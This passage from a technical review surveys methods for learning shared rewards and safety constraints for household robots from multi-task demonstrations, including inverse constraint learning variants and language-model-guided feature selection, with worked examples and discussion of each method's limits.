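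Both methods need to run policies in the training tasks' environments, or at least to know their dynamics. *Generalize and Guide* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) needs only recordings from the training tasks, because the robot practises only on the new task. It trains one discriminator, a network that separates expert behaviour from other behaviour, on all the tasks together. Given a demonstration and an action, the discriminator estimates whether an expert at that task would have acted that way. A second reward term, learned on the new task, rewards the robot for returning to states the expert visited. In simulated maze, block-stacking and arm tasks, the method succeeded 81.2% of the time on average, 24.7 percentage points above the best competing method for each task.

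That success may be weak evidence that the discriminator has learned shared conduct. Training labels an action from one task as wrong when it is paired with a demonstration of another task. Gentle movement common to every task is therefore labelled both right and wrong, which probably makes the discriminator better at recognising the task than at recognising shared conduct.

### One shared term for every task

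In the methods above, the networks mix the shared part with the task. An engineer cannot take out the part about people, test it, and add it to a reward for a job that nobody has demonstrated. Glazer and colleagues keep the two parts separate:

r_t(s, a, s′) = r̄_t(s, a, s′) + f(s, a, s′)

Here r̄_t is the known reward for task t, s′ is the state after the action, and f, called the common-sense reward, is a learned network that every task shares.

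To learn f, they give each task its own policy and build a discriminator for each task around the shared f:

D_t = exp(f + r̄_t) / (exp(f + r̄_t) + π_t(a|s))

D_t estimates the probability that a move came from the expert, and π_t(a|s) is the probability that the task's current policy would have made it. If exp(f + r̄_t) is 0.6 and the policy would make the move with probability 0.2, D_t is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Training then repeats these steps:

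1. Run the current policy on one task and record its attempts.
2. Adjust f so that D_t rises on the expert's moves and falls on the policy's.
3. Improve the policy, using r̄_t + f as its reward.
4. Go on to the next task, which has its own policy but the same f.

Since r̄_t is fixed, f has to account for the difference between doing the task and doing it the way the expert does. With only one task, f could fit that difference using cues specific to that task, such as the route to a particular drawer. Those cues don't help with a button or a coffee machine, so training on several tasks should favour what the experts have in common.

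At the start of training, f is random and can disrupt the task. The researchers therefore multiply it in step 3 by the fraction of the maximum task reward that the policy is earning, so f counts for more as the policy improves. After training, they keep f and discard the policies. A new policy can then train from scratch on a new task, using that task's reward plus f, without any demonstrations of it.

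They tested the method on Meta-World, a set of simulated tasks for one robot arm. Meta-World has no rewards for conduct, so they invented two. One penalises hand speeds other than 0.8, and the other penalises motor commands whose total size differs from 3. Policies trained on the true rewards served as experts.

With a single task, reaching past a wall, the method learned from 60,000 expert trajectories. The policy trained alongside f matched the expert's speed, but a new policy trained from scratch on the finished f did not, even on the same task with the same target. The correlation between f and the true speed reward was 0.18. A likely reason is that f and the policy are trained alternately, so at each stage f only has to correct the policy's current mistakes. The final f may help a policy that is nearly right but be of little use to an untrained one.

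Next, they trained f on five target positions within one task. New policies reached 82% to 93% of the target speed on new positions in that task, but only 20% to 50% on other tasks. A policy trained on task reward alone reached about 40% of the target speed in the final experiment, so this f seems to have had almost no effect outside its own task.

The final experiment used six tasks with five positions each. On an unseen task, f now correlated at 0.88 with the true speed reward and 0.81 with the true reward for command size. The table shows how policies behaved on that task, averaged over five runs.

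| Reward used in training | Hand speed | Task success | Command size | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task reward and true conduct reward (expert) | 0.81 | 100% | 2.95 | 100% |
| Task reward alone | 0.32 | 100% | 1.57 | 100% |
| Task reward and learned f | 0.69 | 98.9% | 2.75 | 99.9% |
| Whole reward learned, with no separate f | 0.11 | 67.5% | 1.30 | 63.5% |

The learned term closed about three-quarters of the speed gap between the expert and task reward alone, with almost no loss in task success. The method in the last row did worst, even though it had demonstrations of the test task and f did not. So both the separation and the variety of tasks seem to matter.

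The experiment is a favourable case, though. Both conduct rewards apply at every step of every demonstration, so evidence about them is always present. Distance from people, by contrast, matters only when somebody is nearby, which may be true of few recordings. The target speed was also higher than the arm would have chosen for itself, so the result gives little evidence about gentleness. The demonstrations did not come from people, and nothing ran on a physical robot. The method also needs the task reward r̄_t to be right. If an engineer makes the same mistake in r̄_t across several tasks, f will learn the error and carry it into every new task.

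Engineers can also write rewards like these two by hand. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses one short formula to penalise large commands, sudden changes in command and fast joint movement, with the same weights in every task. Moderate changes to the weights made little difference to performance. Learning f would be more valuable for behaviour that is hard to write as a formula, but Glazer and colleagues did not test any such behaviour. A large enough task reward could outweigh even a perfect f, because f is only one term in the reward.

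### When one task's recordings can fill gaps in another's

Suppose nobody else came into the kitchen while people demonstrated the cup task, but several others were there when they cleared the plates. Advocates of multi-task learning would like to use the plate recordings to learn how the robot should act around people during the cup task. *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Tran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) proves that this works under certain conditions.

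They assume that the expert's behaviour in each task is a mixture of a few shared patterns. A policy gives every action in every state a score, its log-probability relative to a reference action. For task i the score is

Θ_i(s, a) = W_i · Φ(s, a)

Φ(s, a) lists the scores for action a in state s under the shared patterns, and W_i lists how much of each pattern task i uses. Recordings from all the tasks help estimate Φ, while task i's own recordings determine W_i. The method then converts the scores into rewards, using a fixed convention to resolve the remaining ambiguity. The reward for task i can be correct even in states that its own demonstrator never visited.

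For this to work, the tasks that visit a state must be varied enough to reveal every pattern there, and each task must also visit states that reveal how much of each pattern it uses. For example, the robot can learn from the plate recordings what avoiding a person looks like. But if avoiding people is a separate pattern and nobody appears in any cup recording, the data cannot determine how much the cup task uses it. Glazer and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that f counts equally in every task. This is sensible for not hitting people but doubtful for speed, because a full cup requires more care than an empty plate.

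For each task, Tran and colleagues measured how well their learned reward matched the true one in states visited in other tasks but not in that one. With 128 tasks and 500 decisions per task, the correlation in simulated highway driving was 0.88, compared with 0.74 when a similar method fitted each task alone. The figures were 0.53 and 0.39 in a maze of four rooms, and 0.78 and 0.18 in a simulated recommendation service. Methods that pooled all the data as if it came from a single task did poorly.

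They also deleted recordings to find out what the method depended on. Removing recordings from the tasks that revealed most about one pattern increased the error in that pattern more than removing the same number without regard to pattern. Somebody collecting data for a kitchen robot should therefore make sure that people appear in several kinds of job, and not just record more hours of the same one. None of these experiments involved a robot arm or human demonstrators.

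### Splitting the reward when the task is only partly known

Jang, Song and Park (2023), in *Inverse Constraint Learning and Generalization by Transferable Reward Decomposition*, relax the assumption that the engineer knows the task reward. Their engineer supplies only a family of possible task rewards, usually built from one or two features such as the distance to the goal. The method then works out both parts of the reward from demonstrations:

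1. It infers a total reward r with ordinary IRL.
2. It searches the family for the task reward r_p whose policy behaves most like the policy for r.
3. It takes the remainder, r_c = r − r_p, as the part to carry over to other tasks.

Many pairs of rewards add up to the same r, so the second step chooses the pair whose task reward explains as much of the behaviour as possible. For example, when an arm carries an object on a tray, distance to the goal can explain why the tray moves but not why it stays nearly level, so the reward for keeping it level goes into r_c.

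For a new task, the method turns the learned reward r_c into a cost by reversing its sign. It sets a limit at the highest cost at any step of the demonstrations, and the robot then trains on the new task's reward with that limit as a constraint.

In simulation, the demonstrations came from a policy trained to carry a bar-shaped object without tilting it more than 15 degrees. The method learned from 32 demonstrations and was tested on 6,000 set-ups with three kinds of object, where its success rate reached 89.1%. Several competing methods did about as well when the start and goal resembled the demonstrations, but their success rates fell sharply with new objects. In a separate reaching test, the constraints those methods had learned still correlated strongly with the true task reward, so they included parts of the original task, while the correlation for r_c was close to zero.

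Jang and colleagues then used a physical arm, a Franka Panda. After learning from 16 demonstrations with the bar, the arm also carried a T-shaped object it had not seen before, without large tilts. In another run, it moved a ball along a new curved wall at the required distance, using a policy trained in simulation. They presented these runs as examples and did not report success rates. Here too, the demonstrations came from a trained policy, not a person.

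The quality of the split depends on the family of task rewards. If demonstrators carry the cup past the kettle to fill it, and the family contains only distance to the table, the detour is attributed to the shared part, r_c. The robot might then carry the plates past the kettle too. Jang and colleagues learned each constraint from one kind of job, so their data could not reveal such a mistake. Recordings of other jobs in which demonstrators never go near the kettle could reveal it.

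### Teaching the features before the reward

Tasks can also share features, with separate weights learned for each task. In *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2022) let people teach features directly. To teach closeness to a laptop, a person holds the robot's hand above the laptop and then draws it away until the distance seems comfortable. This movement is called a feature trace. The person doesn't have to give any numerical values, because the method assumes only that the feature decreases steadily along the trace.

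Each earlier state in a trace should therefore score higher than each later one. A trace of 31 states, the average length in one of their tests, gives 465 ordered pairs. A small network φ learns from them through the formula

P(s scores higher than s′) = exp φ(s) / (exp φ(s) + exp φ(s′))

A second training term pushes every trace to start at the same high value and end at the same low value. Once the robot has the features, it learns their weights from a few demonstrations or corrections.

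The robot can also detect a missing feature. When somebody pushes the arm, it calculates the most efficient push that would have had the same effect on the features it already has. If the real push took far more effort, the person was probably trying to change something else, and the robot asks for traces of a new feature.

Bobu and colleagues collected traces on a physical seven-joint arm for six features. One feature was closeness to a person, which counted more in front of the person than at their side. Four traces were enough for closeness to the laptop and height above the table, while more complicated features needed more traces. They then gave the robot two known features and taught it a third. They compared the resulting reward with one that a neural network had learned from full demonstrations. The reward built from features was closer to the true reward for every amount of data.

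They also ran a study with 12 people, most of them men with technical backgrounds. Because of the pandemic, participants taught features by dragging a simulated arm with a mouse. These features were noisier than an expert's but far better than random. With two known features and one from a participant, the reward still beat the neural network, even though the network had learned from expert demonstrations on the physical arm. When participants taught all the features, the advantage was no longer reliable. Errors in several features probably add up, so teaching a whole reward this way may require a better interface than a mouse.

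A feature for closeness to people can serve both the cup task and the plates task, but the robot still has to learn how much closeness matters in each. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) also shares components, such as contact, stability and speed, across simulated manipulation tasks. It gives equivalent quantities the same name in every task, so the position of scissors and the position of a pot are treated as the same kind of measurement. Training across tasks then strengthens relationships that recur and weakens those that appeared only because of how one task named its quantities.

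Sharing a feature can still go wrong if its importance depends on the situation. A robot needn't keep its distance from a cold stove or hold an empty cup upright. *Context Matters* (Forsey-Smerek, Shah and Bobu, 2025) handles this by changing the feature and keeping its weight fixed. The method learns a calibrated feature that depends on both the original feature and the rest of the state. When the stove is off, every distance from it gets the same value, so distance doesn't affect the reward. When the stove is hot, being close affects the reward strongly. The person's general preference for safety over speed stays the same in both cases.

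To learn this, the robot shows a person two situations and asks which one better respects a single feature. If the feature is closeness to a laptop, the person might choose an empty cup beside the laptop over a full one. With simulated users, the method needed a tenth as many questions about overall preference to match the accuracy of competitors that had learned a shared representation from as many as 50 different rewards. A few direct questions about context can therefore replace a lot of multi-task data, if somebody already knows which features to ask about. In person, 12 participants taught the robot their own preferences about context, which differed between participants.

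## The case for learning a separate limit that every task must obey

A kitchen robot should not break plates, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023) use this example in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* to argue that a robot should learn such a rule once, separately from any particular task, and then obey it in every task. A friend making toast in someone's kitchen knows not to break the plates, but a robot's owner may never think to tell the robot.

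A shared reward term, like the one Glazer and colleagues learn, can also discourage a robot from breaking plates, but enough task reward will outweigh it, whereas a hard limit applies no matter how much reward the task offers.

People don't want to record a robot breaking plates, so the demonstrations contain only acceptable behaviour. This makes the rule hard to learn, because the method has to infer it from what people avoided.

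### Better paths that nobody took

Suppose the task reward favours quick trips and the straight path past the seated person is the quickest, but the demonstrator guides the arm around them in an arc. If the demonstrator was trying to do the task well, something probably ruled out the straight path. Inverse constraint learning (ICL) relies on this inference, and it normally needs a known task reward to tell which paths would have been better.

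Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the inference into a calculation. They start from the noisily rational model, in which better paths are more probable, and give zero probability to any path that breaks a constraint C:

P(ξ | C) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z(C) if path ξ obeys C, and 0 otherwise

R(ξ) is the total task reward of path ξ, and Z(C) is the sum of exp(R) over all the paths that constraint C allows. Forbidding a path makes Z smaller, which raises the probability of every path that remains. The most likely constraint is therefore the one that removes the most probability without forbidding any path a demonstrator took.

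Suppose exp(R) is 6 for the straight path, 3 for the arc, and 1 for a long way round the far side of the table. The probability of the arc is then:

- 3/10 = 0.3 with no constraint
- 3/4 = 0.75 if the straight path is off limits
- 3/3 = 1 if the long way round is off limits too

Forbidding a slow but harmless route makes the demonstration more probable. Scobee and Sastry point out that if the search can forbid any combination of states and actions, the best answer is always to forbid everything that nobody demonstrated.

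More recordings help to some extent. If only the straight path is really off limits, each demonstrator has a one-in-four chance of taking the long way round, so the chance that none of ten demonstrators takes it is about 6%. But some harmless movements, such as reaching behind the kettle while carrying a cup to the table, are so pointless for the task that they might not appear in a thousand recordings.

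The search therefore needs a reason to stop. An engineer can restrict it to a list of plausible constraints, or subtract a penalty for the size of the constraint set, as in the objective that Liu and colleagues give in their survey. Scobee and Sastry add constraints one at a time, each time choosing the one that removes the most remaining probability, and stop when the next one would improve the fit by less than a threshold. They measure fit by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which in the kitchen example is minus the logarithm of the arc's probability. Forbidding the straight path lowers the divergence by 0.92, and forbidding the long way round lowers it by another 0.29. A threshold of 0.5 would stop the search before it forbids the long way round, but the 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used in their own tests would not.

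The researchers tested the method on a simulated 9 × 9 grid with 100 demonstrations. It found the constraints that affected the route but missed a ban on moving diagonally away from the goal, a move nobody would have made anyway. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, it could fit the data closely while forbidding many harmless things. In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers had already estimated the reward from people crossing the same space when it was empty. The method detected the obstacle but also marked three open squares as forbidden. A lower threshold would have covered more of the obstacle but might also have added more false constraints.

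The method also requires every demonstration to obey the rule. If somebody swings the arm too close to the person in even one recording, the method will not learn to keep that distance, so somebody has to remove any such recordings first.

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended this approach from lists of forbidden states to neural networks, starting from the same likelihood and uniform prior over constraint sets. A network can handle a continuous range of arm positions, but using one adds no evidence about places that nobody visited.

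### One constraint for many tasks

Recordings of other tasks can supply some of that evidence. Nobody goes near the sink in the cup recordings, so a constraint learned from them alone may forbid the sink. But people do go there to wash plates. A constraint learned from both sets of recordings would allow the sink and could still forbid breaking a plate, which nobody does in either set.

Kim and colleagues' method is called multi-task ICL. It assumes that the reward for each task is known, that all the tasks share one constraint, and that the dynamics are the same throughout. The constraint is a function c that assigns a cost to each state and action. Training goes as follows:

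1. Choose a starting c. The only candidates are those under which the experts in every task stay within the cost limit.
2. For each task, train a policy that earns as much of that task's reward as it can while staying within the limit under the current c.
3. Change c so that it assigns as much cost as possible to the policies trained so far and as little as possible to the experts.
4. Train the policies again under the new c, and repeat. At the end, keep the version of c that works best on data set aside for checking.

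In symbols, step 3 chooses c to maximise

Σ [ J_c(π) − J_c(π_E) ]

where J_c is total cost under c, π is a trained policy and π_E is the expert for the same task. The sum runs over all tasks and all rounds so far, and an extra term keeps c from jumping about between rounds.

In the first round, the cup policy might cut straight past the person, and the plate policy might drop plates into the sink because that is quicker than lowering them. Experts do neither, so step 3 raises the penalty on both. In the next round, the policies learn other shortcuts. Some of these will be harmless actions that an expert takes in another task, and c cannot penalise them without also penalising that expert.

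The code trains a network to output a cost of 1 for states that the policies visited and −1 for states that the experts visited, with all the tasks mixed together. If an expert visits a state in any one task, that state's cost therefore falls for every task.

Each task has its own multiplier λ in step 2, so the same c can have a small weight in the cup task and a large one in the plate task. A shared reward term, by contrast, has the same weight in every task.

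Kim and colleagues first tested the single-task version on the ant, a simulated four-legged robot. One constraint limited its speed and the other kept it on one side of a slanted line. Given the form of the constraint, the method recovered the right numbers to within 0.01. When the researchers added noise to the experts' actions, the method no longer recovered the constraints exactly, but the resulting policies earned more reward than the noisy experts and were just as safe. So a policy can be safe on its own task even if the constraint behind it is somewhat wrong, but the errors matter more on a new task, which may take the robot to other places.

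### The ant in the maze

The main test of sharing used a maze divided into a 10 × 10 grid. The ant could walk through the walls, but each step inside one added a unit of cost. The ten tasks, one for each cell in the right-hand column, could each begin from either of two corners on the left. The experts were policies that obeyed the true wall constraint.

Kim and colleagues compared four ways of using the recordings. The table counts cells in their published maps. All four maps include every real wall, so they differ only in how much open floor they wrongly mark as wall.

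| Data used to learn the walls | Open cells marked as wall (of 64) | Goal cells marked as wall (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| One task | 15 | 7 |
| Ten tasks learned separately, then averaged | 16 | 6 |
| Ten tasks learned separately, highest cost kept | 33 | 10 |
| Ten tasks pooled in one network | 0 | 0 |

A robot that obeyed the single-task map could not complete more than half the tasks. Averaging ten such maps was no better. Most experts have no reason to visit a particular goal cell, so most of the separate networks lack evidence that it is open, and their high costs probably outweigh the low costs from the few that have it. Taking the highest cost across the maps is worse, because an error in one network is enough to close a cell. In the pooled network, one expert's visit can show that a cell is open even when the other nine tasks suggest it is closed.

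The result supports pooling, but the test was favourable. The ten goals fill the whole right-hand column, so every cell there appears in some expert's recording. Kim and colleagues also measured performance only on those same ten tasks. They simplified the hardest part of the method too. Instead of training a new walking policy in every round, they planned a route on the grid and used ready-made controllers to walk the ant north, south, east or west. In a kitchen, each round would require training a full policy for each job.

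### How many tasks are enough

Kim and colleagues give two conditions under which the learned constraint should work on new tasks. The stricter one guarantees that the method can identify the true constraint exactly. If a policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, a flat boundary separates policies that obey the constraint from those that break it. Locating that boundary takes as many independent points as there are dimensions, so the condition requires as many distinct expert policies as there are state-action pairs, or 400 for a 10 × 10 grid with four moves. All the experts must be optimal, and none may be a mixture of others. Each must also give up some reward because of the constraint, since an expert whose best route was already legal doesn't help locate the boundary.

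Kim and colleagues consider this too much to ask. Their second condition settles for good behaviour on average, and assumes that the training tasks and the new tasks are random draws from the same distribution. Suppose there are N candidate constraints, a task lasts T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Their proof then implies that the following number of tasks, K, is enough:

K ≥ (2T² / ε²) × ln(2N / δ)

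With that many tasks, the estimate of how much the policies' average cost per task exceeds the experts' is within ε of the true value for every candidate, with probability at least 1 − δ.

For a task of 10 steps, with 1,000 candidate constraints, an error of at most one forbidden step per trip, and a 5% chance of failure, the formula gives 2 × 100 × ln(40,000), or about 2,120 tasks. For a task of 20 steps, it gives about 8,480. With only ten tasks of 10 steps each, the theorem only limits the error to about 15 forbidden steps per trip, which is no guarantee because each trip has just 10 steps.

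The maze needed only ten tasks because it was far from the worst case that this bound covers. Its goals were spread out, and a wall looks the same in every task. Somebody who collects data for a real kitchen can't count on either condition, but can at least choose the tasks. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) automates the choice. It tracks how uncertain the constraint is in each region and selects the starts and goals for new demonstrations that should reduce the uncertainty most. That could take many fewer recordings than random tasks, although people would have to demonstrate routes they might never otherwise take.

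A constraint can satisfy the second condition by performing well on average and still fail badly in one job in a hundred. If the constraint is a rule about people, that one failure may matter more than the average.

### Staying within what people have shown

All of this depends on knowing each task's reward. Suppose a demonstrator guides the arm in a wide curve only because it is easier on the wrist. If the reward covers only speed, ICL will treat the curve as evidence that the straight path is forbidden. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) consider it unrealistic to assume that rewards are known for most real recordings, such as those of drivers who have different routes and styles but follow the same rules of the road.

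The CoCoRL method assumes only that every demonstration was safe and that costs are weighted sums of known features. It doesn't require knowing why people did what they did. If the demonstrated policies each stay within a limit on average cost, a robot that picks among them at random for each trip, with any probabilities, also stays within it.

Suppose the features are seconds spent near a person and seconds spent moving fast. One demonstrator averages 0 and 4 per trip, another 2 and 0, and a third 0 and 0. On a graph, these three points form the corners of a triangle. Every point in the triangle is safe, including 1 second near a person with 2 seconds of fast movement. A trip with 2 seconds near a person and 4 of fast movement lies outside, and no demonstration shows that it is safe. For a new task, CoCoRL looks for the policy that earns the most reward while keeping its feature totals inside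 the triangle.

Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy inside the set is safe, however badly the demonstrators did their tasks. No larger set has this guarantee, because for any policy outside, some constraint fits all the demonstrations but forbids that policy. If the demonstrators were also good at their tasks, the robot's loss of reward shrinks to zero as demonstrations accumulate, but it can take many of them. If the true safe region has 100 corners, their bound gives a figure of about 15,200 demonstrations for a 95% chance of losing no reward.

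The CoCoRL experiments used small grids and a driving simulator, with policies as demonstrators. In the simulator, a car approached a four-way junction under limits on speed and distance to other vehicles, among other things. CoCoRL drove safely throughout, and with about 200 demonstrations it also earned high rewards. With fewer demonstrations, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the small safe region, so the car waited in front of the junction. IRL methods earned decent rewards and mostly avoided crashes, but they broke the speed and distance limits when those conflicted with the task.

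Kim and colleagues, who worked on the problem at the same time, object that CoCoRL treats all unseen behaviour as unsafe, so it can only replay what experts have done and may do very badly on a new task. The objection is right for the small grids, where the features record every state and action. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that picking the best existing demonstrator for each new reward gives the same result there. The objection is weaker for the junction. In one test, CoCoRL learned to drive straight across from demonstrations that contained only left and right turns, which a program that copied the demonstrators could not do. CoCoRL accepts a new motion if its feature totals match some mixture of old ones.

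How restrictive CoCoRL is therefore depends on its features. A short feature list leaves room for new behaviour, but if the list omits plates, CoCoRL does not protect them. The safety proof also assumes that the features cover everything the true constraint depends on.

Lindner and colleagues object that a single shared penalty cannot always reproduce what experts do under a shared limit, even when the rewards are known. Kim and colleagues reply that this does not apply to multi-task ICL, because the method scales the constraint separately for each task. They still disagree about whether it is more reasonable to assume that an engineer can write down what each demonstrator was trying to do, or that the robot will do well enough if it stays close to what people have shown it. For a household robot, the first assumption seems plausible for fetching and carrying but doubtful for jobs like tidying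 up, which people do in their own way.

### Telling a shared rule from a personal taste

A later method tries to learn both the rewards and the shared constraint. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, start from a pile of recordings by people with different tastes and no labels to say who made which. Their method, MOCI, goes back and forth between sorting the recordings and explaining them:

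1. Estimate how likely each recording is to come from each type of person.
2. Adjust each type's reward weights to fit the recordings that probably belong to it.
3. Among the states that nobody visited, forbid the one that most improves the fit for all the types together. Continue until the improvement falls below a threshold.

The third step is Scobee and Sastry's search with several rewards instead of one. If one type avoids a place only by preference and another type goes there, the search does not forbid that place.

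In the test, simulated walkers crossed a grid. Some liked grass and some liked rocks, but none could enter water. From 20 recordings on a 5 × 5 grid, MOCI's map of forbidden cells had a mean squared error of 0.027, compared with 0.25 for a version of Scobee and Sastry's method and 0.36 for the neural-network version. If each cell is counted as either right or wrong, MOCI got less than one of the 25 cells wrong, while the other two got about six and nine wrong.

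Separating the two types of walker contributed little to this improvement, however. When Shah and colleagues ran MOCI with only one type, the error over 50 repetitions was 0.0267, and with two it was 0.0233, a difference much smaller than the variation between repetitions. Most of the improvement over the older methods probably comes from learning the reward instead of fixing it in advance. MOCI still forbids some harmless cells that neither type had a reason to enter, because different preferences, like different tasks, only add coverage of places that somebody wants to go. It also requires the number of types to be set beforehand, which is hard to do for a real household.

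### Learning a limit without breaking it

In every round, multi-task ICL trains policies under a constraint that is still wrong, and those policies try whatever the constraint has not yet ruled out. This is harmless in simulation, but on a physical arm the first few rounds would break many of the objects it handles.

In *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) have the robot make these mistakes only in a learned model. Their method, CF-KKT, uses only safe demonstrations and a known task reward. It first trains a network to predict how the robot's state changes after each command. Then it randomly changes the commands in a short segment of a demonstration and predicts what would have happened. If the changed segment would have earned more reward than the original, including an estimate of future reward,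 CF-KKT labels it as probably forbidden.

With a perfect model and a perfect demonstrator, this label is always right for at least one step of the changed version, because the demonstrator would have taken the better alternative if it had been allowed. A second part of the training uses the demonstrations themselves. Wherever a small change in the path would have increased the reward, the constraint must have prevented that change, so the method places the edge of the forbidden region there. The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions express this reasoning and give the method the second half of its name.

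Zhang and colleagues compared CF-KKT with ICSDICE, a method that also avoids new trials but needs recordings of policies that may have broken the rule. In four simulated mazes, they measured the overlap between the learned and true forbidden regions, where 1 is a perfect match. CF-KKT averaged 0.707 and ICSDICE 0.425. A planner spent 4% to 9% of its time inside real obstacles when it used CF-KKT's maps, compared with 14% to 21% when it used ICSDICE's.

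Another five tasks used simulated walking and running robots. CF-KKT learned from 50,000 recorded steps, while ICSDICE had another 200,000 from poorer policies. CF-KKT reduced violations by 35% to 97%. For an ant with a blocked path, violating steps fell from 82 to 15 per 1,000-step episode, and the reward rose slightly. On three of the five tasks, the robot was safer but earned less reward.

CF-KKT also infers less from the fact that nobody visited a place. Reaching behind the kettle earns nothing, so no imagined alternative goes there for a higher reward, and there is no particular reason for the method to forbid it. But its evidence comes only from near the demonstrations, where the learned model is accurate. It also depends more on the demonstrator's skill than CoCoRL does. A person who guides the arm clumsily misses many better paths, and the method may treat them all as forbidden. These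 tests used policies and controllers as experts, not people guiding an arm by hand.

### How cautious to be

The experts in different recordings may not be equally careful. One person might keep the cup half a metre from everybody, while another keeps it only 20 centimetres away. A method that learns a single cost for each situation has to blend these levels of caution. *DIAL* (Yoo and Seo, 2025) learns a distribution of costs from demonstrations of several tasks, and does not fix the degree of caution until the robot gets a new task.

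The adjustable setting is the conditional value at risk, the average cost over a chosen percentage of cases, taken from the worst. Suppose a certain distance from a person has a cost of 1 in 10% of cases and 0 in the rest. The ordinary average is 0.1. The average is 0.5 over the worst 20% of cases and 1 over the worst 10%. With a limit of 0.3, the robot may use that distance under the ordinary average but not under either of the others. An engineer could choose the strictest setting for a full cup of tea and a looser one for a tea towel, with no new demonstrations.

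DIAL also trains a policy to explore as widely as possible within the learned limits, which gives the robot a safe starting point for new tasks. Yoo and Seo report better safety and higher success rates than competing methods in simulated control and navigation tasks, without a hand-written cost for each task. Someone still has to set the level of risk, however, and the demonstrations cannot be used to determine it for a task that nobody has demonstrated.

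### Rules about the order of events

Some household rules concern the order of events. A robot may carry a blender jug only after the lid is on, and may reach into a cupboard only after opening the door. Most of the methods above evaluate each moment separately, so they cannot express such a rule unless the state includes a record of the past.

*ILCL* (Cho, Jang and Park, 2025) keeps the alternating structure of multi-task ICL but replaces the cost network with a logical formula, which can contain words such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In each round, a genetic algorithm recombines and alters a population of formulas to search for one that every demonstration satisfies and earlier policies break. The search favours short formulas. A new policy then trains under the best formula.

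In one simulated task, the robot had to avoid red areas at all times and blue areas until it had reached a green one. From 20 demonstrations, the method produced a formula with nearly the same meaning and distances, which were 0.205 for red (true value 0.2) and 0.267 for blue (true value 0.25). An inspector can read and check such a formula as they would a hand-written rule.

Enforcing the formula was harder than finding it. With one exception, the competing methods, including multi-task ICL, broke the true rule in more than 85.9% of trials in new surroundings. ILCL did better on every task, but it still broke the rule in 63.3% of trials when the robot had to slide a thin peg into a shallow hole tilted at unfamiliar angles. Many of these violations were slight, and a single bad step counted as a failed trial. Cho and colleagues also blame how the policy was trained, which treats breaking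 the formula as a penalty to weigh against reward. Among trials that obeyed the learned formula, about 8% broke the true rule on average, and 11% did in the peg task.

They also ran the peg task on a physical Franka arm, which used a constraint learned in simulation to insert the peg into holes tilted at −25, 60 and 90 degrees. The arm needed about four hours of further practice for each angle, and the researchers report no success rates. During this practice the robot may still break the rule, even though it has already learned the right one, so for plates and people the engineer would need a controller that blocks forbidden movements before they happen. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) takes a step toward this by building such a controller from a constraint learned with multi-task ICL.

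## The case for taking shared constraints from language models

Recordings that could teach a robot the right limit may never exist for rare or dangerous situations. Few people will repeatedly demonstrate carrying hot tea around a laptop so that a robot can learn the detour, and nobody should demonstrate using a knife next to a small child. But people have described accidents like these in manuals, news stories and complaints, and language models have trained on much of that text.

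A language model may also help avoid unnecessary constraints. Inverse constraint learning can forbid reaching behind the kettle because no demonstrator had a reason to do it. A language model can draw on what people write about kettles, which rarely includes warnings against reaching behind a cold one. A rule written in words also covers objects that don't appear in any recording. For example, "Keep liquids away from electronics" applies to a tablet the robot has never encountered, and the owner can read the rule and change it.

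Researchers use language models to choose which features the reward depends on, to write rules, or to judge behaviour directly. Success at one of these jobs is weak evidence about the others, because each requires different things from the robot's perception. Once a model has chosen the features, the robot only has to measure them, for example by tracking the cup and the laptop. A rule about liquids and electronics requires the robot to recognise both categories in any kitchen. To judge behaviour directly, the model must identify everything relevant in the camera image and return a judgement before the arm completes its movement.

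### Choosing what the reward depends on

Hwang and colleagues use language models to choose features in Masked IRL. Their robot learns a single reward network that takes a person's instruction as an input, so it can serve people with different preferences. The state consists of 19 numbers for the position and rotation of the robot's hand and the positions of the person, the laptop and the table. Training goes as follows:

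1. A person demonstrates a path and gives a short instruction, such as "Stay away".
2. If the instruction is vague, a language model compares the demonstration with the shortest path between the same two points and suggests what the person meant. If the demonstration bends away from the table, it may suggest "Stay away from the table". If several readings fit, it returns all of them.
3. Another language model takes the clarified instruction and marks each of the 19 numbers 1 if it matters and 0 if it doesn't. This list is the mask.
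4. The reward network learns from the demonstrations by ordinary IRL, with an added penalty for reacting to anything marked 0.

The training loss in the last step is

L = L_IRL + w × Σ |r(s⁽ʲ⁾) − r(s)|

Here s⁽ʲ⁾ is the state with random noise added to number j, the sum runs over the numbers marked 0, and w sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose only the laptop matters, but raising the table changes the reward from −2 to −5. That adds 3 to the sum. The network can avoid this penalty by learning a reward that doesn't depend on the table.

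Deleting the numbers marked 0 would be simpler than using a penalty, but any mistake in the mask would then remove information permanently. With a penalty, the demonstrations can still correct the mistake.

Hwang and colleagues tested this with simulated people who could seek, avoid or ignore each of five things: closeness to the table, the laptop, the person and the person's face, and the angle of the mug. They measured how often the learned reward picked the better of two paths in new layouts. The main baseline, a network that received the instruction but no mask, needed on average 4.7 times as many demonstrations to match Masked IRL. Deletion worked well with perfect masks but poorly with masks from the language model.

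When the instructions were vague, the suggested meanings included the right one 76.4% of the time. Clarifying an instruction before making the mask raised the share of marked numbers that mattered from 53% to 71%. The share of important numbers that the masks missed also rose, from 9% to 12%, whereas the masks missed none when the instructions were clear from the start.

For the test on a physical Franka arm, two experts guided the arm through 1,200 demonstrations of 50 preferences. Without further training, Masked IRL chose better paths than the baseline and lost 44.8% less reward. It chose among previously recorded paths, so the test does not show how the arm would behave on a path planned with the learned reward.

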